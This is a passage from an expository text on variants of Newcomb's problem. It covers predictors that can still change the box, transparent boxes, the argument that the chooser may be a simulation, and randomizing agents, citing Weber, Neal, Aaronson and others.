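An agent might suspect that the predictor can still change the contents of the box. An anonymous reader of Aaronson's blog post about Newcomb's problem, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, suggested that changing the contents is a simpler explanation of a flawless record than perfect simulation.

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, builds a game around such a suspicion. First the predictor puts an amount $x$ in the opaque box, either $1,000,000 or nothing. Then the agent chooses without seeing it. The agent believes that, with probability $p$, the predictor will then see the choice and be able to change the contents to match. Its expected winnings are

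$$\text{one box} = (1-p)\,x + 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad \text{both boxes} = 1{,}000 + (1-p)\,x.$$

Taking one box is at least as good as taking both if $p$ is 0.001 or more, whatever $x$ is. So the agent should take one box if it thinks there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor can still change the contents.

If the predictor knows $p$, it can decide correctly at the start whether to fill the box, without simulating the agent. It has to assume that the agent maximizes its expected winnings, so it would be wrong about a convinced one-boxer who was sure that the box couldn't change. If the predictor didn't know $p$ and thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, it could fill the box every time and predict 99.9% of agents correctly.

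Weber finds that a certain kind of risk-loving agent is a problem for the predictor. Suppose an agent with $p = 0.001$ enjoys risk so much that it values a sum of money by its square. If it thinks the box is full, it takes both, because it will very probably get $1,001,000 and doesn't mind a small risk of ending up with $1,000. If it thinks the box is empty, it takes one, because it prefers a tiny chance of a million to a certain $1,000. It therefore does the opposite of what it thinks the predictor expected, without wanting to defy anyone. Game theory assumes that each player foresees the other's strategy, so the predictor can't be right either by filling the box or by leaving it empty. The predictor could make the agent predictable by threatening never to reward one-boxing, but the threat isn't credible, because the predictor wants to be right and would fill the box if it got the chance.

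In the standard problem, the agent knows that nobody can change the contents, so $p$ is zero. Weber's agent then takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. His game gives a good reason to take a single box, but only to people who doubt one of the rules.

### Two transparent boxes

An agent may be able to work out what is in the opaque box before choosing. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about a philosophy student on a game show. The predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, and she knows that her fellow students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Neal points out that this is essentially the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where evidential and causal decision theorists widely agree that she should take both.

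When the agent can see the money, the prediction is revealed, and the agent's response function determines whether it can come true. The usual rule is to fill the box if the agent will take one box. But what the agent will do may depend on whether the box is full, so the rule needs to be more specific. Here are two possible versions:

- Rule A: fill the box if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.
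- Rule B: fill the box if the agent would take one box on seeing it empty.

| Agent's response | Predictions that would come true | Winnings under rule A | Winnings under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one | "One" | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always takes both | "Both" | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes one if full, both if empty | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both if full, one if empty | Neither | $0 | $1,001,000 |

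No predictor can be right about the agent in the last row if a full box counts as predicting "one" and an empty box as predicting "both". Neal concludes that the transparent version isn't entirely coherent. But a predictor can still follow rule A or rule B perfectly with this agent, because each rule only requires knowing how the agent would respond to seeing the box in one particular state. Defiance earns the agent nothing under rule A and the largest possible prize under rule B.

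The agent in the third row has a different problem, because a predictor that may use either rule can leave the box empty to save money and still be right. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful predictor can control an agent in this way by choosing which prediction to share. They add that the agent chooses its pattern of responses, so it can choose one that works to its advantage. If it would take one box even on seeing it empty, an accurate predictor has to fill the box. This policy costs the agent nothing as long as the predictor is accurate, but if the predictor makes a mistake, the agent takes an empty box and gives up $1,000.

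### Whether the agent is the simulation

Aaronson and Neal argue that, like the automaton, a person facing a very accurate predictor couldn't tell whether they were the original or the copy. In his blog post, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a predictor that can do this contains another you. Pinching yourself to check that you are real doesn't help, because the simulated you feels the same pinch.

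Neal works out what this means for the choice. He assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious, that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the person or the simulation, and that in either case it wants the real person to get the money. If the agent is the real person, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The expected gain from taking one box is

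$$\tfrac12 \times (-1{,}000) + \tfrac12 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 499{,}500.$$

So causal decision theory also recommends taking one box, even though the choice has no effect on the past. More generally, an agent with confidence $s$ that it is the simulation should take one box if $1{,}000{,}000\,s > 1{,}000\,(1-s)$, that is, if $s > 1/1001$.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) applies this idea to a predictor that is only 75% accurate. The predictor tosses a coin. After heads it fills the box at random, and after tails it simulates the agent. The probability $s$ that the agent should give to being the simulation depends on a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. In the puzzle, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Some philosophers think that on waking she should give heads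 a probability of 1/3, and others say 1/2. The first answer makes $s$ equal to 1/3 and the second makes it 1/4. Both are far above 1/1001, so the agent should take one box either way.

The controversy matters only if the predictor hardly ever simulates anyone. Suppose it runs a simulation with probability $c$ and otherwise fills the box at random, so that its accuracy is $(1+c)/2$. The reasoning that gives 1/3 in the original puzzle gives $s = c/(1+c)$ here, which is above 1/1001 exactly when the accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in evidential decision theory. The reasoning that gives 1/2 leads to $s = c/2$ and a threshold of about 0.501.

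Neal accepts that a simulation might not care about the real person. An agent with this attitude should choose as if it were real, and the two theories then disagree as before. But he finds the attitude bizarre, because the agent never knows that it isn't the real person. He also accepts that the problem may no longer be Newcomb's, since the agent can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the real box.

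The argument doesn't apply to predictors that don't recreate the agent's thoughts, such as one that relies on statistics about similar people or on a proof about a program's code. A reader named Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, not your inner feelings. Aaronson replied that a choice could depend on any memory, however obscure. Many people's choices don't depend on obscure memories, though. Wolfgang also pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person accepted it. The predictor would then no longer need a simulation, and the solution's reason for taking one box would disappear.

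Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics. He supports this with an "impersonal" version in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box, and nobody's if most take both. Suppose participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and initially consider the two equally likely. A typical participant who takes one box should then be 80% confident that most people do the same and that the opaque box is full. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend taking one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

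Neal thinks the same causal reasoning applies when the predictor sorts people into categories and makes a different prediction for each. An evidential decision theorist can reply that one-boxers usually leave richer in that case. A two-boxer can answer that the predictor had already filled most of the one-boxers' boxes, and that each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

### Agents that randomize

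An agent that uses a truly random device can't be perfectly predictable, but the predictor may know the probability $p$ that it will take one box. What the agent should do depends on how the predictor uses this number:

| Predictor's rule | Average winnings when $p$ is between 0 and 1 | Best value of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the box empty if the agent randomizes | $1{,}000(1-p)$ | 1 |
| Fill the box with probability $p$ | $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p)$ | 1 |
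| Fill the box if $p$ is above 1/2 | $1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000(1-p)$ if $p$ is above 1/2, otherwise $1{,}000(1-p)$ | Just above 1/2 |

(The last column gives the best policy for an agent that can choose $p$ before the prediction.)

The first rule is Nozick's. Neal finds it unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who thinks about logarithms. Aaronson uses the second rule to argue that randomizing doesn't avoid the paradox, although the predictor's guess matches the choice only half the time if $p$ is 1/2.

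Under the third rule, an agent that takes one box with a probability of 51% wins $1,000,490 on average, which is more than a reliable one-boxer gets. It also knows what is in the box. As Neal points out, an agent that has settled on a probability of 80% can infer that the predictor expected it to take one box. It then has a reason to ignore its device and take both boxes. A predictor that foresees this will leave the box empty.

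Randomizing can also help against a predictor that uses simulations. In Neal's example, the predictor runs three simulations of the agent and predicts the majority choice. The simulations and the real agent each independently take one box with the same probability $p$. The best value of $p$ is about 0.99983, which gives the real agent roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking both boxes and getting the extra $1,000. That chance is worth about 17 cents. The predictor leaves the box empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes, and that risk costs about 8 cents. On average, the agent wins about 8 cents more than the million dollars it would get by always taking one box.
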